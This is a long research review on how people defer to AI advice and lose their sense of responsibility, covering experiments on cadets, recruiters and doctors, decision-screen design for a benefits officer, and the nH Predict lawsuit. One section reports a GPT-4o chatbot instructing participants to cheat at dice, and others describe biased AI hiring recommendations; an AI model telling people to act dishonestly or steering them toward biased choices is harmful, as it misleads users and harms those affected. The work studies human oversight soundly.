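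Ten of the 21 cadets with a human adviser (48%) changed their answer, as did 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser (49%). With groups this small, a real difference of 25 percentage points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed. The study also had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer just because they were asked the same question again.

The assistant then reversed its advice and recommended protecting civilians even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again. About a third of all the cadets gave final answers that protected civilians more than their original ones, and only one gave a final answer that protected them less.

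Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after giving way. That is hard to establish because every cadet heard the case for protecting civilians last. Those who seemed to recover their principles may just have been following the latest recommendation. If the assistant had argued for civilians first and the lowest total second, the same cadets might have ended up sacrificing the civilians.

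In their written explanations, no more than 8% of cadets' responses at either stage said that they had simply done what the assistant told them. After the first piece of advice, about half gave the assistant's reason, that fewer people would die. If the cadets had been in Milgram's agentic state, we would expect more of them to mention following orders, though people may not recognise that state in themselves. A cadet who adopts the assistant's argument as his own can feel fully responsible for the result.

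Some cadets with the robot scorned it. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." One cadet called the human adviser an idiot, but nobody questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning. As a group, the cadets with a robot still changed their minds as often as the others. Those who distrusted the robot may have been the ones who didn't change their minds, or the argument may have persuaded people who would never have deferred to the robot itself.

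In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, AI recommendations swayed people more when they came with reasons, which is some evidence that the argument matters. Those reasons were only a sentence or two of philosophical justification, spoken by a synthetic voice. A fraud score alone gives no reasons, but newer systems can easily produce reasons for every file.

### Choosing whom to interview

Job applicants whom recruiters wrongly reject will probably never find out why. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the applicants were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good qualifications. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, which helped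 to disguise the study's purpose and identify participants who weren't paying attention.

Everyone made the first choice without help. For the other three, they saw recommendations that the researchers had written to look like an AI's. One set was balanced, one was moderately biased towards a racial group, and one recommended only members of that group. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models. They also reversed it for some participants, to see whether people would follow a bias that contradicted the usual stereotypes.

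These are the estimates for well-paid jobs:

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white applicants | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | equally | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Only white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly, in whichever direction it ran. But the 90% figure needs careful interpretation. Participants had to pick three people, and only four were suitable, so they had to choose more from one group than the other. Anyone who accepted both of the AI's recommendations counted as favouring the recommended group, even though they usually also chose one applicant from the other group to interview.

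Because the four candidates were equally qualified, following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and someone could honestly defend each choice. The injustice appears only when the same preference recurs across many vacancies, and a person who fills a few of them may never notice it. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson says that people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases" unless the bias was obvious. Even when the AI recommended only one group, people followed it nine times out of ten.

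A low opinion of the AI didn't reliably protect people from its influence. Among those who called its recommendations poor, the chance of favouring white applicants for well-paid jobs still fell by about 45 percentage points when it recommended only the other group. The analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions after choosing, but the result suggests that an operator who says he takes little notice of an AI's score could be wrong.

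The researchers also tried an implicit association test, an exercise that employers use in unconscious bias training. People sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and differences in their speed are supposed to reveal which ideas they associate with each other. The researchers' version took about five minutes and paired racial groups with high or low status. Half the participants took it before screening the applicants and half afterwards.

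According to the University of Washington, bias dropped by 13% when people took the test first. In the paper, preference for Black or Hispanic applicants for well-paid jobs rose by about 13% among people who had taken it first, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. In the comparison with Asian applicants, the main change was that people chose them less often for badly paid jobs. This runs against a stereotype but doesn't help Asian men who want those jobs.

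Wilson and colleagues found that the exercise changed how people matched racial groups to high-status and low-status jobs, but did not significantly change how closely they followed the AI's recommendations. The exercise may therefore make recruiters a little less prejudiced but leave them just as dependent on a biased AI.

### A chatbot that tells people to cheat

People also differ in how willing they are to take orders from a machine. *When Humans Obey AI* introduces the Obedience to AI Scale, a ten-statement questionnaire developed in six studies with 972 people. It measures whether people regard AI as a legitimate authority and whether they defer to it. High scorers tended to be less open and less agreeable, to see more human qualities in AI, and to think less critically when using it.

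In the last of the six studies, a chatbot built on GPT-4o acted as the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a dice game. Those with higher scores on the scale behaved more dishonestly.

This is close to what a harmful instruction from a machine would look like in practice, but it is weak evidence that the instruction caused the cheating. High scorers also had more of the "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others), and such people may cheat at dice whether or not anyone tells them to. The study proposes that some people obey out of submission and others out of a wish to dominate and exploit. The second group may welcome an order to cheat because it gives them an excuse, much as the dice players who received written advice followed it only when it suited them.

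A company that used the scale to pick out risky operators would need to be careful, because a timid employee who believes the system knows best might score about the same as a cynical one who enjoys having someone else to blame. The timid employee might stop obeying the system if he learned how often it was wrong, but the cynical one probably would not, since he could still blame it.

### Why the results conflict

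The table shows the results of five of the studies that compared a machine with a human:

| Study | What the machine did | Result for the machine | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grzyb and colleagues | Ordered electric shocks | 90% obeyed | 90% obeyed |
| Maj and colleagues | Ordered tedious work | 63% obeyed | 75% obeyed |
| Lanz and colleagues | Gave unethical instructions as a supervisor | Lower compliance | Higher compliance |
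| Xu and colleagues | Recommended good deeds as a supervisor | Compliance of 0.34 and 0.45 | Compliance of 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Tossell and colleagues | Advised on a moral dilemma | 49% changed their answer | 48% changed their answer |

People mostly followed machines less than humans when the machine was in charge, but about as much when it advised someone else who was in charge. This may be because employees obey a supervisor partly out of concern for what she may think of them or do to them, and people seem to worry less about a machine's opinion. An adviser only has to seem right about the question, and people readily believe that a machine is good at recognising photographs or adding up deaths. The role matters more than the wording, since Xu's AI supervisors phrased their instructions as polite recommendations and people still followed them less.

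The robot in Milgram's laboratory doesn't fit this pattern, because it gave orders and people obeyed it as much as they obeyed the professor. The best explanation is that it had the university's backing. Haslam and colleagues analyzed Milgram's own versions of the experiment and found that the experimenter's legitimacy affected obedience separately from how firmly he gave directions. A robot can get legitimacy from the institution that uses it, while an AI that is itself the supervisor has less of this backing. But the robot that supervised tedious work also belonged to a team of researchers, and people obeyed it less than they obeyed a human. Either institutional backing loses its effect when the work drags on, or the shock experiment was too small and too easy to complete to reveal a real difference.

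The results probably depend more on what people could see for themselves. The Australian cadets had the stranger in front of them and ignored the software, while Holbrook's participants could no longer see the evidence and followed the robot. The Belgian cadets, who could study the whole radar display before deciding, felt less responsible with a machine's help but didn't become significantly more willing to attack.

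Seeing the harm and seeing the evidence may protect people in different ways. Tossell's cadets read how many civilians would die, and about half refused to change their minds, many of them arguing that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians hadn't. Knowing the harm gave them a reason to reject an argument they understood. Holbrook's participants had also seen pictures of children who might die, but those pictures didn't show whether the robot was right about the photograph. Although seeing them made participants more reluctant to attack, they still followed random advice most of the time. The people choosing job applicants could read every CV, but the four candidates were equally good, so nothing in the CVs contradicted the AI, and the harm was spread over applicants they would never meet.

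By this reasoning, the benefits officer is in a poor position to resist. His system gives him advice rather than orders, so he has no overbearing machine to resent. A government department backs the system, and the harm happens in a kitchen he will never see. His one advantage over Holbrook's participants is that the evidence still exists and he can look at it for as long as he likes, though the payslips will help the cleaner only if the officer opens them.

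## How the decision screen can keep the operator responsible

The designer of the benefits officer's screen can strongly influence whether he opens the payslips. She could put them beside the fraud score, hide the score until he has read them, or rename the "suspend" button. These changes address different reasons for pressing the button, so she needs some idea of what is going wrong before choosing.

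In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for overseeing an AI system effectively. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when and how to use that power, control over his own actions, and the intention to prevent harm. On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, whether or not he intends to prevent harm.

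An officer who mistakenly trusts the score lacks knowledge. The disengaged officer meets the first three conditions and lacks only the intention, because he can leave the payments running, has a fair idea of what the payslips contain, and is wide awake. He is therefore fully responsible, even if he hardly feels it. More information won't help much unless it also changes how he sees his own part in the harm.

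This table pairs seven changes to the screen with the problem each should reduce. The pairings are inferences from Bandura's theory.

| Change to the screen | Problem it should reduce | Condition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at least two real options | Loss of a meaningful choice | Power |
| Ask for the operator's judgment before showing the machine's | Automation bias, displacement of responsibility | Knowledge, intention |
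| Require a written reason | Displacement and diffusion of responsibility | Intention |
| Show the case for and against | Automation bias, one-sided moral justification | Knowledge |
| Name the act and the person plainly | Euphemistic labelling, disregard of consequences, dehumanisation | Knowledge, intention |
| Make managers state rules instead of vague goals | Plausible deniability | Intention |
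| Avoid wording that makes the system seem a moral agent | Displacement onto the machine | Intention |

None of these changes gives an exhausted or bored officer control over his attention. That depends mostly on his hours and his workload.

### Options that are really open

In the delivery-drone experiment, people felt less responsible only when the AI left them a single action. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that makes no real difference, such as a broken stop button or an override that the organisation ignores by default. But they count an unattractive option as real, so by their standard the officer has a real choice even if every refusal leads to an unpleasant conversation with his manager.

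A meaningful choice also requires two options the operator could reasonably take. The designer can at least make it as quick to continue the payments as to suspend them. She could also add a button for "I can't tell yet", because many flagged files are unclear.

The officer might never press "I can't tell yet." *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. When they had money at stake, they still declined only 7% of the time with AI advice, but the money made them more likely to override the advice, and they got more answers right. If a department's officers never press "I can't tell yet," that doesn't mean they are always sure.

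### Judging the case before seeing the score

If the officer reads the file and records a decision before he sees the score, the score can't influence how he reads the file. If he wrote "leave running" and then suspended the payments after seeing the score, he would also be overturning his own decision, and he could no longer truthfully say "the system flagged her, I just pressed the button".

Asking for a judgment first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a term for any design that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with pictures of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement, with help from a simulated AI that identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to wait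 for the suggestion, ask for it, or make their own choice before seeing it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw its suggestion at once, a fairly small difference (d = 0.36). In these cases, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, those who saw the suggestion at once 8%, and the forcing groups 27%, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

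Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference, with 57% of ingredients right compared with 56%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also makes people rely less on correct advice. The officer would therefore stop fewer honest families' payments but miss more frauds.

In a newer test, one of three experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether pairs of face photographs showed the same man. In one condition, they saw the AI's answer beside the photographs. In another, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their own. The AI's answers were correct for 92.5% of the pairs.

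People accepted wrong advice in 2.12% of all decisions when it appeared beside the photographs and in 0.9% when they had answered first. The second figure leaves out another 1.92% of decisions, in which the person and the AI had made the same mistake, so the AI gave no advice and the mistake stood. With these included, people who answered first agreed with the AI's mistakes in 2.82% of decisions, more often than those who saw the advice beside the photographs. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the two conditions.

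The benefits office could easily repeat this error. If the officer takes a dislike to the cleaner's file and the system has also flagged it, a screen that alerts him only to disagreements will never send him back to the payslips. He should have to look at them before recording his judgment, whether or not the system has flagged the file.

Having the operator decide before seeing the AI's advice may also lead to worse decisions when the AI is good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with ordinary reference material scored 75%. Those who assessed the case before seeing the AI's assessment scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85%. The gap between the two AI groups could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten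 points. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher, and that difference was statistically significant.

Recording a judgment doesn't make people stick to it either. The military cadets in the study by Tossell and colleagues had all chosen how to divide the deaths before receiving any advice, and about half still changed their answer. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who had first reached the right diagnosis sometimes gave it up for a wrong suggestion.

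Buçinca, Kokje, Everett and their colleagues scored people's answers but didn't report how responsible those people felt. Asking for a judgment first might make the officer feel much more responsible without making him any more accurate, or the reverse. It is plausible that asking first commits him, but accuracy scores can't confirm that.

Only files that score above 0.8 reach him, so he knows the machine flagged every file before he opens it, even if the designer hides the score. To get an independent judgment from him, the department would have to mix unflagged files into his queue and pay for the time he spends on them.

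### Making the operator work harder

A designer can also make operators think by asking them questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none.

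People who had examined the plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who had answered "what if" questions, but the effect was small (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1). Those who had examined assumptions didn't do significantly better than people who had answered no questions, which is the comparison a designer would care about.

A further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants ranks the four groups' accuracy in the opposite order from the unadjusted figures, with the assumptions group worst. It also shows people as more accurate on the faulty drafts than on the sound ones, which again reverses the unadjusted figures. Ghosh and colleagues may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in that analysis. If they did, the questions about assumptions improved accuracy compared with no questions; otherwise, they reduced it. Until somebody checks, the study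 gives little reason to add such questions to a screen.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites discouraging results from a setting closer to the officer's. In an experiment with 373 people, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric decisions about violence risk. They failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. Buçinca and colleagues had also found signs that forcing helps people more if they enjoy thinking hard. A department can't count on every officer to enjoy it, especially after dozens of files.

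Making the AI's advice easier to check may work better than making it harder to accept. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Moving the payslips onto the main screen lowers that effort, whereas a questionnaire adds work to every file and leaves the payslips two clicks away.

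### Reasons, and the case on both sides

An officer who must write down why he stopped a family's income has to imagine somebody reading it, and "The system flagged her" looks weak as the only reason. In the flight-simulation study that Cummings reported, people who had to justify themselves made fewer automation-bias errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the conditions that the strength of the bias appears to vary with.

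If only one decision needs a reason, it should be the suspension of payments, because a wrong suspension does the serious harm. Many departments would instead ask for a reason when an officer overrides the system. Sterz and colleagues suspect that this could stop people from overriding it when they can't think of a good explanation. Their hypothesis is sensible, since an officer who merely feels uneasy about a file would have nothing to put in the box and so would suspend the payments.

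Even then, the officer may write "to protect public funds" forty times a morning. He would be practicing moral justification, and his manager would learn nothing from it. The form could instead require a fact, such as what evidence besides the score supports the suspension. He could still paste in a stock phrase or have a chatbot write one, but an officer who hasn't opened the payslips would at least have to notice that he has no such evidence.

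A screen can also lay out the evidence on both sides. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises existing forcing designs because they still explain only the machine's decision. An officer could think hard about why the cleaner scored 0.87 without wondering what else might explain the mismatch in her wages. If the screen listed "hours change every week" as evidence against suspension, he would see an innocent explanation and find it harder to think only of the public money he was saving.

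The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues used something like this. After the doctor and the AI had each assessed a case, the system produced a table listing the possible diagnoses, who had proposed each one, and the evidence for and against it. Both groups with AI got the table, so the trial can't show how much the table contributed. Everett and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the overall design, because doctors in an earlier study had gained no significant benefit from an ordinary chatbot on the same cases.

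The trial also revealed a weakness in such tables. When the doctor went first, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases. When the AI went first, this happened in only 3%, so the AI seems to have followed the doctor. An officer who tells the system that he suspects fraud might likewise get back a table that agrees with him. The system should therefore prepare both columns before it receives his opinion. It must also have read the payslips, or the column against suspension could be empty only because the system hadn't seen the evidence.

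Tossell and colleagues also recommend showing competing values together. Their cadets heard two opposing cases one after the other, and many seem to have followed the one they heard last. Presenting both at once would remove the advantage of coming last, although the experiment didn't test this.

### Saying who does what to whom

The "suspend" button could read "Stop this family's income from Friday". Above it, the screen could show that the household includes two children and how much money it would lose. The officer could no longer mistake the suspension for file maintenance, and he would find it harder to assume that the family has savings.

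The evidence for this comes mainly from older research. Milgram's participants obeyed less when the learner was close, and Bandura's supervisors punished people less harshly after hearing those people praised. Those studies changed far more than a label, so a line of text would probably have a weaker effect. Seeing plain numbers doesn't stop people from changing their decisions, since Tossell's cadets changed their answers with rough death tolls in front of them.

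Details about a person can also bring in prejudice. A name or photograph might win sympathy for the cleaner but reduce it for another claimant. The recruiters who followed biased recommendations knew that the applicants were people. It seems safer to show what the claimant stands to lose than what she looks like. Officers will also get used to the new wording, and those who don't may find it very distressing to press three hundred such buttons a month. Some drone crews suffered from seeing their victims clearly but still fired.

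The person who sets the system's goals needs a different screen. In the dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated much less when they had to write explicit rules than when they could turn a dial towards profit. A form could therefore make the head of department write "suspend payments before anyone has contacted the claimant" instead of letting him choose "maximise recoveries". He could still approve the rule, just as a quarter of the dice players still cheated when they had to write the rules, but he couldn't later deny asking for the suspensions.

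The same rule might make things worse at the officer's level. Once it is in writing, he can treat it as binding and attribute the suspension to the rule rather than to himself. The rule should explicitly allow him to depart from it. Otherwise, the department will have moved the excuse from the manager to the officer.

Finally, the designer can change how the system communicates. Faas and colleagues noticed that people who had a choice of actions shared responsibility for the drone's crash between themselves, the AI and its developer, as if the AI were a moral agent. The researchers worry that overseers will assume a machine has weighed the moral considerations when it hasn't, and they recommend designs that discourage this assumption. All their participants saw the same sort of interface, so the experiment didn't test whether such designs work.

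The designer could replace "The system recommends suspension" with "This claim resembles past frauds". The effect would probably be modest, since the cadets at the radar screen felt less responsible even when their only help was a coloured scale, which is clearly not an agent. The designer must also avoid sentences with no agent, such as "a flag has been raised". She could name the manager who chose the threshold, which would remind the officer that people made this system. But it would also give him a legitimate human authority to shift responsibility to, and the evidence for such displacement is strongest with human authorities.

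### Four seconds or fifteen

Most of these measures take time, because the officer has to read the payslips, form a view, compare two columns or write a sentence. If his department adds all this to the screen and still expects him to finish the same number of files, he will click through it.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested time pressure on 36 Belgian cadets and officers who played drone operators. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's recommendation. In the morally hard trials, an attack would kill enemies but risked harming civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could endanger allied troops.

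On a scale from −100 to 100, average felt responsibility was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 with a 15-second time limit and 70.8 with a 4-second limit. Both differences were statistically significant, though small for a 200-point scale. The drop under time pressure was slightly larger in the morally hard trials, from 73.8 to 70.3.

Salatino and colleagues had expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI and change their decisions. The only effect they report on the rate of attack is that people attacked most when an attack was clearly justified. But the rate of attack is a poor measure of overreliance, because someone who follows bad advice may attack when they should hold fire or hold fire when they should attack, and these errors can cancel out in the overall rate.

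The preprint *Split-Second Decisions* tested this more directly. Cadets and officers again decided whether to bomb a position, and some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. They made more obviously wrong decisions with the AI than without it, but time pressure didn't add to the effect. They also felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially when rushed, though they seemed to regain some of that sense of responsibility when its advice was wrong.

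Other studies have found that people perform worse with less time. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds than with 25. They also cite Rieger and Manzey, who found that people inspecting luggage X-rays did worse with 4.5 seconds than with 9, with or without automated help.

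The difference may come from where people had to look. If a suggestion is obviously wrong, four seconds may be enough to see it. But the cleaner's suspension doesn't look wrong until somebody reads her payslips, and the officer can't do that in four seconds, however morally serious they are. Sterz and colleagues make a similar point about knowledge, and add that an overseer may lose even the power to act if the chance to override lasts only a moment. So speed can defeat these measures by leaving no time to use them, even if it doesn't make people more gullible.

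### Two hundred files a day

Suppose the system sends an officer 200 recommendations to suspend payments each day, and 10 of them would harm honest families. He stops a harmful one only if he notices the problem and then refuses to go along with it. The number that get through is

harms that pass = 10 × (1 − share he notices × share of those he refuses)

The rates in this table are invented, but the lowest is plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly, but only 20% when a suggestion they believed came from an AI was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 46% correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

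| Time per file | Time for 200 files | Notices | Refuses if he notices | Missed | Noticed but carried out | Harms that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 h 7 min | 20% | 50% | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 20 seconds | 1 h 7 min | 20% | 90% | 8 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| 2 minutes | 6 h 40 min | 60% | 50% | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 minutes | 6 h 40 min | 60% | 90% | 4 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 minutes | 16 h 40 min | 90% | 50% | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
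| 5 minutes | 16 h 40 min | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Measures against moral disengagement do little until the officer has time to look at each file, because he can't refuse what he hasn't noticed. If a screen made him feel far more responsible and raised his refusals from 50% to 90%, it would spare four families in a five-day week at 20 seconds a file, and eighteen at five minutes a file.

Giving officers more time also has limits. An officer who has five minutes per file but refuses only half the suspensions he knows are wrong allows more harm than one who has two minutes and nearly always refuses them. Most of the first officer's failures are suspensions he knew were wrong, so he needs a reason or an opportunity to refuse, while the second needs more time with each file. It would be hard to tell them apart from the department's records, because one overrides the system about four or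 five times a day on these files and the other about five.

The table treats noticing and refusing as separate, which makes the disengaged officer look better than is realistic. An officer who doesn't feel responsible for the harm has little reason to look for it, so both rates would probably fall together.

It also leaves out the sound recommendations that the officer wrongly refuses. If he refuses just 5% of the 190 sound ones, nine or ten real frauds continue each day. A forcing design that made him suspicious of everything could easily cause that many wrong refusals.

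Spending five minutes on each of the 200 files would take more than two working days of officer time. The department could instead have the officer review only some of the files, which Sterz and colleagues suggest can give overseers better knowledge of each one. Reviewing 80 files at five minutes each would take him 6 hours and 40 minutes, the same as 200 files at two minutes each. But if those 80 contained only seven of the ten harmful recommendations, and the other 120 files went through unread, about 4.3 harms would still pass even with the highest rates in the table. That is barely fewer than the 4.6 that pass when he spends two minutes on every file. The gain depends almost entirely on how well a person or another program chooses the files.

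### When the best decisions come with the least responsibility

In the drone experiment, people who could select only one action made the best decisions but felt the least responsible. A designer who cared only about accuracy would seem to have good reason to remove the officer's choice.

However, the gain in accuracy was built into the experiment, because the only action the AI left available was correct in every flight that counted towards accuracy. If the AI had sometimes left only a bad action, people could not have corrected it.

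In the benefits office, the system makes 10 harmful recommendations in 200 files. If the officer's screen has only a "suspend" button, all 10 pass and he never wrongly refuses a sound one, so there are 10 mistakes. If he can also refuse, has two minutes a file and has a 90% refusal rate, 4.6 harmful suspensions pass and he wrongly refuses 9.5 sound recommendations, for a total of about 14 mistakes. The single button is more accurate, but it cuts off more than twice as many honest families.

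In the drone experiment, reducing the options from six to two didn't detectably reduce how responsible operators felt, but it didn't significantly improve their decisions either. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove useless options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that designers may be tempted to add a pseudo-option to make it seem that the overseer still has a meaningful choice, and they question whether a human should oversee the system at all if that person's presence improves nothing.

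If a department trusts its system enough to give the officer only one button, it has already decided to suspend the cleaner's payments. It could let the software suspend them and sign the letter itself. Making the officer press the button doesn't protect her, and it gives the department someone to blame. If the department doesn't trust the system that much, the officer needs a second button he can reasonably press and enough time to read her payslips before he chooses.

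## How organisations and laws can make refusal possible

Suppose the officer gets his second button, the payslips on his main screen and five minutes for each file. His manager then announces that anyone who overrides more than 1% of the system's recommendations will have to explain it at their annual review. Out of 200 recommendations, the officer can refuse two without having to explain himself. If ten would harm honest families, he has to either carry out eight of them or exceed the limit and answer for it at his review.

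A better screen doesn't help him with that choice, and may make it more painful because it shows him the children and the lost rent. The target gives him a reason to stop thinking about them. If Bandura was right, people in that position have the most to gain from moral disengagement.

### A target of one per cent

Something similar reportedly happened at naviHealth, which the American insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. NaviHealth manages nursing-home care after a hospital stay for people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million earlier ones and predicts how many days of care the patient will need.

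Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for the coordinators who follow patients through their nursing home stays. In 2022, coordinators had to keep the length of these stays within 3% of the software's prediction. In 2023 the limit fell to 1%. It applied to all of a coordinator's patients together, so ten patients with a combined prediction of 100 days could stay up to 101 days in total.

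One coordinator had 27 patients, including a man with a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, their predicted stays would total 459 days, and the target would let them exceed that total by about four and a half days. An association of nursing homes told the Senate about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days whose doctors had prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. One such patient would use more than three times the allowance for all 27, unless others left early.

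Other patients do leave early, so the target isn't absurd if the predictions are right on average. But with only 27 patients, chance matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of eight days. The total would then vary with a standard deviation of 8 × √27, or about 42 days. A coordinator would miss the target about 46% of the time, even if the software were right on average and every patient left on exactly the right day.

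Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth had fired her for late paperwork and for missing her goals, including this one. UnitedHealth said the company neither used the tool to deny care nor encouraged staff to do so. A spokesperson acknowledged the target but said that it was one of several measures of performance, and that managers didn't apply it to individual patients or judge staff by it alone.

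Lynch used to tell angry families that she was just a messenger and that a doctor made the final decision. This sounds like displacement of responsibility, but she seems not to have believed the excuse, since she also found it hard to look patients in the eye and described a moral crisis. Another former employee said, "I'm part of this gear that's turning." These people apparently felt responsible and carried on anyway. There may also have been many colleagues who felt untroubled and so had less reason to talk to reporters.

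### The company's account and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a much safer arrangement. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve further care but can't deny it. Only the company's roughly 122 medical directors can deny care, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the nH Predict tool. Coordinators use the tool to plan for a patient's return home and to help choose when to review each case.

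As described, this arrangement is close to what a designer worried about obedience would want, because one person can continue the care but stopping it also requires a doctor. But if the former employees are right, the target made approval the risky choice for the coordinator. They also said that naviHealth's doctors had turned down most of their requests to extend a stay, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that coordinators could approve extensions themselves.

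The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had used the software to make decisions it had promised to leave to people. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle at 91. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

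The complaint is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains that this is the share of denials reversed on appeal, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody can tell from those appeals how many of the 9,980 unappealed denials were wrong, since people with strong cases may be the most likely to appeal. Because so few patients appeal, a doctor who relied on appeals to learn of his mistakes would hear of very few.

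A judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. Those two depend on the insurer's written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires the insurer to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the plaintiffs won at least part of what they wanted in six of seven categories. The order does not settle whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

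It does cite a Senate investigation that found the insurer's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, so the software may not have caused it.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the allegations and notes that the court hasn't certified the case as a class action. A spokesperson said the suit "has no merit" (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. But at a hearing on 1 September,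 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others, so a trial may come later.

### Explaining the decision to a named person

Organisations can do better than removing bad targets by having officers explain their decisions to a particular person. An officer who expects to explain himself has a reason to open the payslips, and can't easily treat the decision as the system's.

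In the flight-simulation study that Cummings reported, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for speed. A department that asks its officers only about their backlog should therefore ask about accuracy or overall performance instead.

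The participants were students. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested professional pilots, telling them that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. That could mean accountability works only when people feel it themselves, or just that careful pilots also say they feel accountable.

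The newer experiment, in which paying people for accuracy made them more willing to override an AI, is consistent with the student study. Paying people for accuracy and asking them to justify themselves both give them a reason to check, though the two measures are different.

Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, helps explain why requiring people to justify their decisions sometimes fails. People think more self-critically if they are told before making a decision that they will have to explain it to someone whose views they don't know. If they know what the listener wants, they tend to go along with it. If they find out only afterwards that they must explain the decision, they defend it.

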